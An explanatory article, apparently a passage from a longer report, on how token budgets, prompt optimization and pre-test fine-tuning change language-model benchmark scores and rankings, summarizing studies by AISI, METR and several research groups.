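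OpenAI reports that a tenfold larger budget improved performance on AISI's cyber range by up to 59 percent, which could mean a relative increase of 59 percent or a gain of 59 percentage points. AISI's own figures point strongly to a relative increase. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model, completed an average of 16 steps. A gain of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, more than Opus 4.6 completed in total. A model that reached 16 steps after a 59 percent relative increase would have completed about 10 with the smaller budget, a gain of roughly 19 percentage points.

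The best model in that evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI found that its performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer version, which levelled off within the same budget. A newer version of a model may level off at a budget where the older one was still improving, because it has less left to solve.

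McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) later extended the work beyond cyber tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same scaffold and much larger budgets than testers usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

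The table shows how many percentage points the average score rose as the budget increased beyond the most that testers usually allow. The last column compares the models' success rates when they used their whole budget on one run and when they divided it among ten.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain | One run → ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
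| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% → 78.4% |

More tokens did not reliably raise scores. On HealthBench, a much longer run added almost nothing, while ten separate runs helped a lot. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely around their averages, by about 11 and 10 points respectively, which suggests that some models benefited much more than others. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

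The newest models generally gained less from splitting their token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Switching every model from one run to ten would therefore tend to help the older models more, even with the same total number of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, and a group of ten runs as successful if any of the runs was. This is reasonable for software that a user can check automatically, but generous for a medical question, where somebody would have to know which answer to believe. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

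Readers often cannot tell how much of this applies to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the five benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Forty-two gave no token limit, and 28 did not report how many answers a model could submit in each run. They recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets across a wide range, which is impossible with scores that lack these details.

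### Why a shared limit can hide progress

Giving every model the same token limit tends to hold back the strongest models most. This is probably because the limit rules out the longest tasks first, and weak models would have failed those anyway. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, across cyber and software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

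The token budget affects the trend over time as well as the scores. AISI estimated time horizons on its cyber tasks at different budgets, defining a time horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. One model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to 4 hours. For current frontier models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

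The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it exceeds the longest task in the narrow cyber suite behind these estimates, which AISI says takes a person 12 hours. Reading a whole curve from one long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did, is also a problem. METR notes that an agent might work differently if it knew it had only a small budget, much as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Stopping a long run early could therefore understate what the model would have done with a small budget from the start. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

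Still, the direction of AISI's result matters for measuring progress. Every model in the comparison received the same number of tokens, but the estimated rate of progress depended on that number.

It is less clear how often curves cross between successive generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually started solving tasks at smaller budgets and also went further at large ones, so their curves tended to spread apart without crossing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that models trained with more computation scored higher at any inference budget, and that performance levelled off in every period it examined. Crossings seem more likely between rivals of similar strength, where a small difference in gains is enough to change the order.

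The clearest crossings in these studies are between AI agents and people. Liu and colleagues compared agents with past contestants in programming competitions. The agents improved quickly but levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. METR (2026) has proposed using such a crossing as a measure. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents.

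### Equal tokens or equal money

Comparing people with agents requires a common unit, and money is the obvious one. Measuring by cost can also change a comparison between two models. With 100 million tokens each, the invented model A scores 60 percent and model B scores 56. But if A's tokens cost four times as much, the money that buys 100 million tokens from B buys only 25 million from A, which would then score 54 percent. At equal cost, the curves now cross when B uses about 194 million tokens and A about 49 million.

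Token counts give a more stable record of how a test was run than spending does, because they don't change when a company offers a discount. But a token from one model may contain more text than a token from another, and developers charge different prices. A customer with a fixed budget will learn more from a comparison that spends the same amount of money on each model.

Neither tells a customer what a solved task will cost. For that, testers can use cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, it takes an average of 1/p attempts to get a success, so the expected cost is

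C / p

Suppose one model solves a task 60 percent of the time at $30 an attempt, and another solves it 20 percent of the time at $4. On average, the first costs $50 per success and the second costs $20. The second is the better buy if the user can easily recognise a correct answer and has time to retry, but the first may be worth the extra money if a wrong answer could do harm before anyone notices it.

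Cost per success can also help testers decide when to stop a run. It tends to be high for very short runs, because they rarely succeed, and for very long ones, because testers keep spending money after the model has made a fatal mistake. For example, if $1 runs succeed 2 percent of the time, each success costs $50. If $5 runs succeed 25 percent of the time, each success costs $20, but if $20 runs succeed 40 percent of the time, the cost is $50 again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on difficult cyber tasks, and AISI suggests looking for the lowest cost per success when choosing a budget.

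Success is cheapest at that point, which may come well before the model reaches its limit. In the example, stopping at $5 would miss tasks that the model can solve only with a longer run. A tester looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do should keep going, especially if doing so costs little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. Most of the expense came from running many tasks and repeating them.

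Cost per success is also incomplete if the price of an attempt omits some expenses. METR argues that spending should include every cost of the work, such as computing time for an experiment that the model runs. Checking answers costs money too, so a model that produces many plausible wrong ones can be expensive to use even if its tokens are cheap. And if the price of tokens halves, an old model's cost per success halves too, even if its success rate and elicitation method stay the same.

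## Giving every model its own best prompt

Prompts are the easiest part of elicitation to equalize, because software can now write them. A tester can give each model its own prompt, found by the same method and with the same effort. When researchers tried this, some models gained far more than others, and most of the rankings they studied changed.

### How automatic prompt optimization works

Automatic prompt optimization searches for the prompt that makes a model score best on practice questions with known answers. It needs a starting prompt and, in most versions, a second language model to rewrite the prompt. The search changes only the prompt, so it also works on models that outsiders can't train.

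*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The experimenters split 100 to 300 questions equally into a training set and a validation set. The software runs the current prompt on the training set and sends the second model the questions that the first got wrong. The second model looks for the cause of the errors and writes several new versions of the prompt. The software scores these on the validation set and keeps the best. After at most three rounds, the experimenters run the winning prompt on separate test questions, so that the final score doesn't come from questions used in the search.

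Suppose a model has to sort customer emails into complaints and enquiries, and it keeps filing polite complaints as enquiries. The second model might add the sentence "A polite message can still be a complaint." If that raises the validation score from 80 to 88 percent, the software keeps the new prompt and looks for the next mistake.

Other optimizers leave the instructions unchanged and add worked examples. The model answers practice questions, and the software saves the correct answers. The software then tries different sets of them in the prompt and keeps the set that scores best. Some optimizers search for instructions and examples together.

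An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same prompt P. With optimization, each model M receives a prompt of its own,

P_M = F(P, M, D)

where F is the optimizer and D is the set of practice questions. If F, P and D stay the same for every model, the models get different prompts from identical treatment. This is a form of equal tuning effort that doesn't depend on the skill of the people doing the tuning. It doesn't guarantee that each prompt is the best one for its model.

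### Rankings after equal optimization

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, compared five models released in 2024, whose names they had to keep confidential. They tested the models on three public benchmarks and five business software tasks, such as extracting data from delivery notes. One optimizer rewrote the instructions for each model on all eight tasks, with GPT-4o as the second model. On the public benchmarks, they also ran an optimizer that chose both instructions and examples.

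The default and optimized rankings were only weakly correlated. Kendall's tau averaged 0.23 when the optimizer rewrote only the instructions and 0.36 when it also chose examples. On individual tasks, it ranged from 0.95 for routing requests to a digital assistant, where scores hardly changed, to −0.40 for questions to a product consultant, where the best model under the default prompt came last after optimization.

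Some of the largest gains came from correcting the format of the answers. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the scoring code took the last number in a response as the answer. On one question, Model D correctly calculated that a man had 91 trees, but its response ended with the statement that he had 91 trees left after 10 years, so the code recorded its answer as 10. The optimized prompt included an instruction to put the final answer at the end. Model D's score rose from 81.3 to 93.0 percent, moving it from joint third place to first.

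Model A's score on the science questions of OpenbookQA rose from 66.4 to 96.8 percent. It had already scored 97.4 percent with a default prompt that included example questions, so it could evidently answer most of them. The 66.4 percent score was probably low because the scoring code only accepted a letter that followed the word "Answer:".

The averages are also low because the default prompts hardly separated the models. On GSM8K, the five default scores lay between 80.7 and 85.0 percent, and each had a standard error of about 2 points because the test had only 300 questions. A new set of questions could have reordered several models even with the same prompts. Sadjoli and colleagues also ran each optimizer only once per model, so they couldn't measure how much its results vary between runs.

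Two of the eight tasks have further problems. The test used all 56 of the database task's questions, so the practice questions came from the test too. For the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the published table repeats the GSM8K scores where the optimized scores should be, so readers can't check the result. Leaving out both tasks barely changes the average tau for rewritten instructions, which becomes 0.25.

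Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found a smaller effect on rankings. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, using HELM, a benchmarking framework that usually gives every model one fixed prompt, and DSPy, a widely used toolkit for building and tuning prompts. Besides HELM's default prompt, they tried the same instruction in DSPy's layout, a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts tuned by two optimizers.

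Average scores in percent across the seven benchmarks were as follows.

| Model | Default prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

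Aali and colleagues report an average improvement of 6%, which means about 6 percentage points. The average score rose from 60.5 to 66.6, a relative increase of about 10%.

Very little of this came from giving each model its own prompt. DSPy's layout raised the average score from 60.5 to 61.4 percent, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. The optimizers reached 66.3, but they added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, while the step-by-step prompt added 164. On these benchmarks, a tester could have gotten almost the whole gain by giving every model the same step-by-step prompt.

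The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the published scores give an average tau of about 0.75. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0 to 21.0 percent under the default prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 35.3 to 34.7. Each score has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 points either way, so Claude clearly caught up, but its 0.6-point lead could be noise. Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompt by test score, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

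The largest of the three experiments, in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), used 1,118 chess puzzles from the website Lichess, half for tuning and half for testing. Each model received a position as text, with a list of legal moves, and had to find every move of the solution. All eight models started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Lesort and colleagues ran six optimizers three times each on every model, except for one optimizer that didn't work with Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of options and can't write text. This made 141 runs in total.

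The next table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, averaged over three runs, with the default prompt and with the optimizer that worked best for that model.

| Model | Default prompt | Best optimizer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9 | 32.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | no improvement | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 1.8 |
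| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Flash Lite started more than 5 points behind Luna and Muse and finished ahead of both. It solved only about 12 more of the 559 test puzzles than Luna and 6 more than Muse. A score of about 33 percent on a test of this size has a standard error of 2 points, so different puzzles might have produced a different winner, though Flash Lite's improvement is much more certain than its rank.

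Most of Flash Lite's gain did not depend on any advantage from the second model in this experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash, also being a Gemini model. Flash Lite also reached 32.4 and 33.2 percent with two optimizers that only insert solved puzzles and don't use a second model.

Only 2 of the 28 pairs of models changed places, which gives a tau of 0.86. Most of the chess models started too far apart for a better prompt to close the gap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a similar pattern with 15 models and three prompts. Changing the prompt typically shifted a model's score by about 14 percent of the distance between the best and worst models. Models in the middle of the table often changed places, and some models moved by up to seven positions, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

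### When only one developer tunes

If prompt tuning raises every model's score by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, but a developer who is the only one to tune gains the full increase as an advantage over its rivals.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, simulated this with six small models from MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models that lets contributors set their own prompts. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use to find similar texts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used AI models to help write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks, then scored all six models on every prompt.

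The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompt for each task and the others kept their defaults. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tried giving one model its best prompts and its rivals their worst. Any of the six could then come first, including bge-small, which was last under the default prompts. Contributors to the public leaderboard set only their own prompts, so this could not happen there, but it could happen in a company's announcement if the company tested its competitors' models itself.

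For most of the models, the published score was above the median for the prompts that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tried. This doesn't prove cheating, since a developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. By contrast, the bge models' published scores were near the bottom of the range on several tasks, so tuning their prompts would partly have corrected an unfair default.

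### Passing a tuned prompt to another model

Testers can share a prompt optimizer, which lets others repeat the search for every model, or they can share a finished prompt. A finished prompt is easier to copy, but it may contain advice that suits only the model it was tuned for.

Lesort and colleagues tested this by giving a tuned prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, to the other seven models in the experiment. The average score rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in 2. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. If testers adopted that prompt as a shared standard, they would help Flash Lite and lower the scores of most of its competitors.

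Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It brought DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6 percent, more than any of the six optimizers had achieved by optimizing for DeepSeek directly. Evidently the optimizers had not found DeepSeek's best prompt. A tester looking for the strongest setup should therefore also try prompts tuned for other models.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested tuned prompts on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Passing a prompt to a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, and about 90 percent of the model's answers stayed the same. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. Some prompts that had improved Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B do worse than with the starting prompt.

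Prompts seem to transfer better between image generators. *ConceptMix++* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 did almost as well with prompts tuned for DALL·E 3 as with prompts tuned for itself. An image prompt describes the picture, and a clearer description may help any generator.

### When the optimizer fails

In 21 of the 141 chess runs, the optimizer returned the original prompt. This doesn't lower the score, but it leaves the tester unsure whether the model was already performing at its best or the search missed a better prompt.

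Other failures make a model look worse than it is. One of the chess optimizers inserted solved puzzles into the prompt without comparing different sets, and Luna's score fell from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. A similar optimizer that did compare sets found nothing better than Luna's original prompt and kept it. Even when Sadjoli and colleagues accepted new instructions only if they raised the score on validation questions, one model lost more than 3 points on the test of consultancy questions.

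They also describe a failure caused by a mismatch between GPT-4o and Model E. GPT-4o had helped write a prompt that contained example questions but did not clearly label them as examples. Model E answered all of them before answering the real question. The scoring code read only the first answer, so it marked the response wrong even when the last answer was right. The procedure was the same for every model, but it produced a prompt that was unsuitable for Model E.

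### Whether reasoning models gain less

A model that already works through a problem before answering should gain less from a prompt that tells it to do so. This fits the results of Aali and colleagues, where the only reasoning model tested, o3 Mini, gained 2.3 points, less than half as much as any other model. Its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from about 6 points to 3, so the default prompt overstated that lead for anyone who would ask Claude to reason.

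In the chess study, Luna and Muse wrote by far the longest responses, averaging about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move, and neither improved significantly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini also did not improve significantly, though they wrote only about 12 tokens per move, so long responses are not the only reason a model may fail to improve.

Some reasoning models have still clearly gained from prompt changes. On the science benchmark GPQA, o3 Mini rose from 57.6 to 66.6 percent when Aali and colleagues just put the default instruction into DSPy's layout. *PromptFlow* (2025) tested an optimizer on classifying text and picking out names, and found that the reasoning model QwQ-32b improved more than Qwen-Max, which has no reasoning mode. Epoch AI's finding that wording now matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks may therefore not hold for every task, or for changes beyond wording.

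### Whether the new ranking is more valid

Sadjoli and colleagues recommend optimizing the prompt for each model when choosing one for a particular application. This makes sense for a company that will tune its prompts anyway. It can ignore the marks Model D lost for mentioning "10 years" after the right answer, because one line in the prompt prevents this.

A changed ranking is weaker evidence for a claim about which model is more capable. It shows that the old order depended on the default prompt, but the new order may depend just as much on the optimizer. Comparing the rankings from two optimizers is one way to check. On OpenbookQA, the two optimized rankings published by Sadjoli and colleagues agree on the order of four pairs of models and disagree on six, for a tau of −0.2. Many of the scores were only a point or two apart, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement.

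The chess results depend on the optimizer too. GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on the model's mistakes, improved the average score of more models than any other optimizer did. If Lesort and colleagues had used only GEPA, they would have ranked the models in the same order as with the default prompt, and Flash Lite would have stayed more than 4 points behind Luna. With SIMBA, which combines solved puzzles with written advice, Flash Lite came first. Taking the best of six optimizers for each model is closer to strong elicitation than using GEPA alone, but a seventh optimizer could change the order again.

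There would be a stronger reason to prefer the optimized ranking if it predicted performance on related tasks outside the benchmark better than the default ranking did. Lesort and colleagues gathered some evidence from outside the benchmark by having three of the improved models, including Flash Lite, play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish from each of ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's own choice. Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 0.56 to 0.53 of a pawn, but none of the three models improved significantly. Luna and Muse did not play, so it is unknown whether Flash Lite would also outplay them.

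## Giving every model the same training before the test

A model that has practised multiple-choice questions will do better on a multiple-choice test than an equally knowledgeable model that hasn't. A tuned prompt can offset some of this advantage, and training can offset more. Several research groups have therefore given every model the same training before testing it, then checked whether the new rankings were consistent across benchmarks.

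### Why newer models scored higher

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks while training a model. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose between two collections of web pages by checking which one leads to better benchmark scores. The researchers regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which breaks the rules of benchmarking. But the practice makes a score depend partly on task familiarity, which is how far a model's training has prepared it for the format and content of the test.

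To see how much this matters, the researchers tested 56 base models on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The researchers split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because developers began to report training on the test task around then.

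Newer models often use more computation in training, which would give them an advantage anyway. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore compared models at equal computation by fitting the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

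The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The experimenters then fine-tuned all 56 models. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the lead was 0.5 points on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones.

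Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately created a gap to see whether their method would remove it. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After they fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. In MMLU, the model picks from four listed answers. On ARC and HellaSwag, testers usually calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. With that method, the newer models had no significant lead. When the experimenters rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from listed answers to probabilities reduced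 their lead on it from about 7 points to less than 1.

The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions, and probably not from greater knowledge. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the lead, because a model that had memorised the answers should also have done better when the format changed.

The evidence from GSM8K is harder to interpret, because training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as the answer format. If so, the equal scores show that the older models could catch up after some extra training, but not that they already had the ability. The extra training did, however, take very little computation compared with the original training.

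Equal training also reduces the apparent rate of progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best score among older models with the best score among all models at each amount of training computation. Including the newer models raised the best scores considerably, but after equal fine-tuning the improvement was only about a sixth as large.

Newer models may still have been better for their users, because the comparison holds computation fixed, while developers kept increasing it. Developers also learned to get the same performance from smaller models. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, and it costs much less to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

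Small models can also do badly on a test because they lack preparation rather than ability. Before fine-tuning, the older models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until their training computation reached about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 6% as much. A researcher looking only at the original scores might have concluded that the ability appeared suddenly in large models.

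Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to forbid it, since outsiders can rarely find out what a model trained on.

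### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They applied it to 61 open models of at most 14 billion parameters, from six families, using 24 benchmarks that covered language, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

For each benchmark, the experimenters gave every model the same training questions, up to a maximum of 50,000. Each model went through them five times at each of three learning rates, which control how much a model changes after each batch of examples. The experimenters saved versions of the model during training, tried them on separate validation questions and kept the best one. They then ran that version on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of the 61 models and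 24 benchmarks. In the few cases where training didn't help, they used the original model's score.

The researchers then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Kendall's tau for every pair of benchmarks. Tau averaged 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 with train-before-test, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs.

Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs. If there are no ties, two benchmarks with the average tau of 0.52 rank 76 percent of those pairs in the same order. With the average tau of 0.76 after equal training, they rank 88 percent in the same order. Equal training therefore cut the typical number of disagreements by half, from about 440 to 220.

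The biggest change was on NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Under direct evaluation, Qwen1.5-14B came 50th of 61, just behind a GPT-2 model with about a fortieth of its parameters. After training, the Qwen model came 14th, so something other than a lack of knowledge had evidently been lowering its score.

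Random variation in the scores doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues counted differences too small to be statistically significant as ties, the average still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. They also found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no extra training, raised the average from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from training.

After equal training, a single number per model captured more of the variation in the 24 scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This combination, called the first principal component, explained 70 percent of the variance under direct evaluation and 86 percent after equal training. For the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74 to 93 percent.

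Zhang and colleagues also compared the benchmark rankings with the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text and requires no test questions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. They used encyclopedia articles, questions from online forums and abstracts of research papers, all from 2025. Every model in the study came out before then, so none could have seen these texts in training.

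Under direct evaluation, the perplexity rankings agreed poorly with the benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.48. After the experimenters fine-tuned the models for each test, tau rose to 0.74. The perplexity of the base models before fine-tuning also predicted their benchmark rankings afterward, with a tau of 0.78. This is some of the best evidence in the study because it suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing order rather than creating a new one.

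The prediction was much weaker for models that had already been trained as assistants, with a tau of 0.51. Zhang and colleagues point out that this training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Training without an answer key

Train-before-test needs training questions, and many benchmarks don't have any. Even when a tester finds suitable questions elsewhere, the choice may affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

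An alternative called test-time reinforcement learning alignment needs only one question with a known answer. The model writes 32 responses to that question, and training rewards the correct ones. Over many repetitions, the model learns what the task requires, including how to present its final answer.

The model then trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It again writes 32 responses to each question, but training now rewards those that match the most common answer. If 20 responses give 91 and the rest give various other numbers, training rewards the 20 whether or not 91 is correct. This works when the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

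Wang and Heckel also showed that this training can fail without a labelled example. A small model trained that way on a medical test with four possible diagnoses answered "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses and scored 25 percent. The training rewarded responses that matched the majority, so it also rewarded giving every patient the same diagnosis. To prevent this in the main medical experiment, they used one labelled case for each of the four diagnoses.

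Wang and Heckel's main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with variants that several research groups had fine-tuned to reason better about mathematics. The variants' published scores were on average 27 percentage points higher than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same training before the test, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants.

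One variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. Its developer had trained it on the output of a stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this improved its reasoning in a way that lasted through the alignment. The lead is also evidence that the method can be used to compare models, because the alignment did not erase every difference between them.

The size of the drop from 27 points is uncertain because the "before" scores came from earlier papers and the "after" scores from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so different prompts or settings could explain some of the change. Results for two small Llama models help to show how much this might matter. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model had a published score of 50.0 percent but scored 46.3 percent after the alignment, even though extra practice should have helped it. The base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5 percent, which accounts for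 about nine tenths of the narrowing of the gap between them.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in task familiarity. But their alignment includes hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which resembles the way some of the variants were made, so the base model may have learned during alignment what the variants had already learned. Apart from one labelled example, though, the base model had only its own responses to learn from, so most of the ability was plausibly already there.

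Training on the test questions might also make a model good at only those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel divided MATH500 into two random halves of 250 questions, trained models on one half and tested them on both. Scores were only slightly lower on the unseen half. The choice of labelled example changed the MATH500 score by less than 1 point.

Direct evaluation can be especially misleading on specialised tests, whose format may be unfamiliar to every model. On the medical test, alignment raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9 to 42.3 percent and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4 to 86 percent. Two Qwen3 models became about as accurate as human doctors. However, the models received all the information about each patient at once. Wang and Heckel did not try the harder version, in which a model has to decide which examinations to request.

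Alignment is slower than direct evaluation, but in one comparison it was much faster than supervised fine-tuning. Direct evaluation of a very small model on GSM8K took 19 minutes. Evaluation took 6.6 times as long with alignment and 32 times as long with fine-tuning on a large set of mathematics problems. The method isn't suitable for programming tasks, because correct programs can differ from one another, which makes them hard to identify by majority vote. Wang and Heckel haven't yet extended it to agents.

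### Training only a prompt

Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, propose a much smaller intervention. They leave the model unchanged and train ten vectors, or lists of numbers, that the software places in front of each question. These "soft prompts" act as instructions without using words. For a model with 7 billion parameters, they contain only about 40,000 numbers in total, and training them takes about 640 examples.

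In a blog post of the same title, Erkan gives the example of a base model that correctly calculates that a girl has 16 seashells. The benchmark requires the answer in the form "#### 16", but the model keeps writing, repeating the question and adding wrong answers. The scoring software marks it wrong. After soft-prompt tuning, the model gives the answer in the right form and stops.

Erkan and colleagues measured knowledge and formatting separately. As they tuned the soft prompts, the share of answers in the right format rose to between 90 and 100 percent, while the share with the right content stayed flat. This makes soft prompts a cleaner way to remove formatting differences than full fine-tuning, which might teach the model new material. In tests with seven models and seven datasets, base models' scores with tuned soft prompts also predicted the ranking of the finished assistants more reliably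 than their scores with ordinary prompts. A developer could use this to choose the most promising base model before paying to turn it into an assistant.

### Whether agreement means validity

Agreement between benchmarks is evidence of convergent validity, but two tests can agree because they share a flaw. If every exam at a school were handwritten, pupils with neat handwriting might score higher in both history and physics, and the two rankings would agree partly because both exams measured handwriting.

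In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the benchmarks showed little discriminant validity after training. The language benchmarks agreed with one another (tau of 0.75) about as well as they agreed with the question-answering benchmarks (0.76). The science benchmarks agreed slightly better with question answering (0.81) than with one another (0.77). Only mathematics was clearly distinct, with a tau of 0.84 among its own benchmarks and no more than 0.77 with any other category.

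Zhang and colleagues infer from this that models with more potential in one field tend to have more potential in others. They may be right, but a high rank on a medical benchmark after training would then be mainly evidence of general potential and would show little about medicine in particular.

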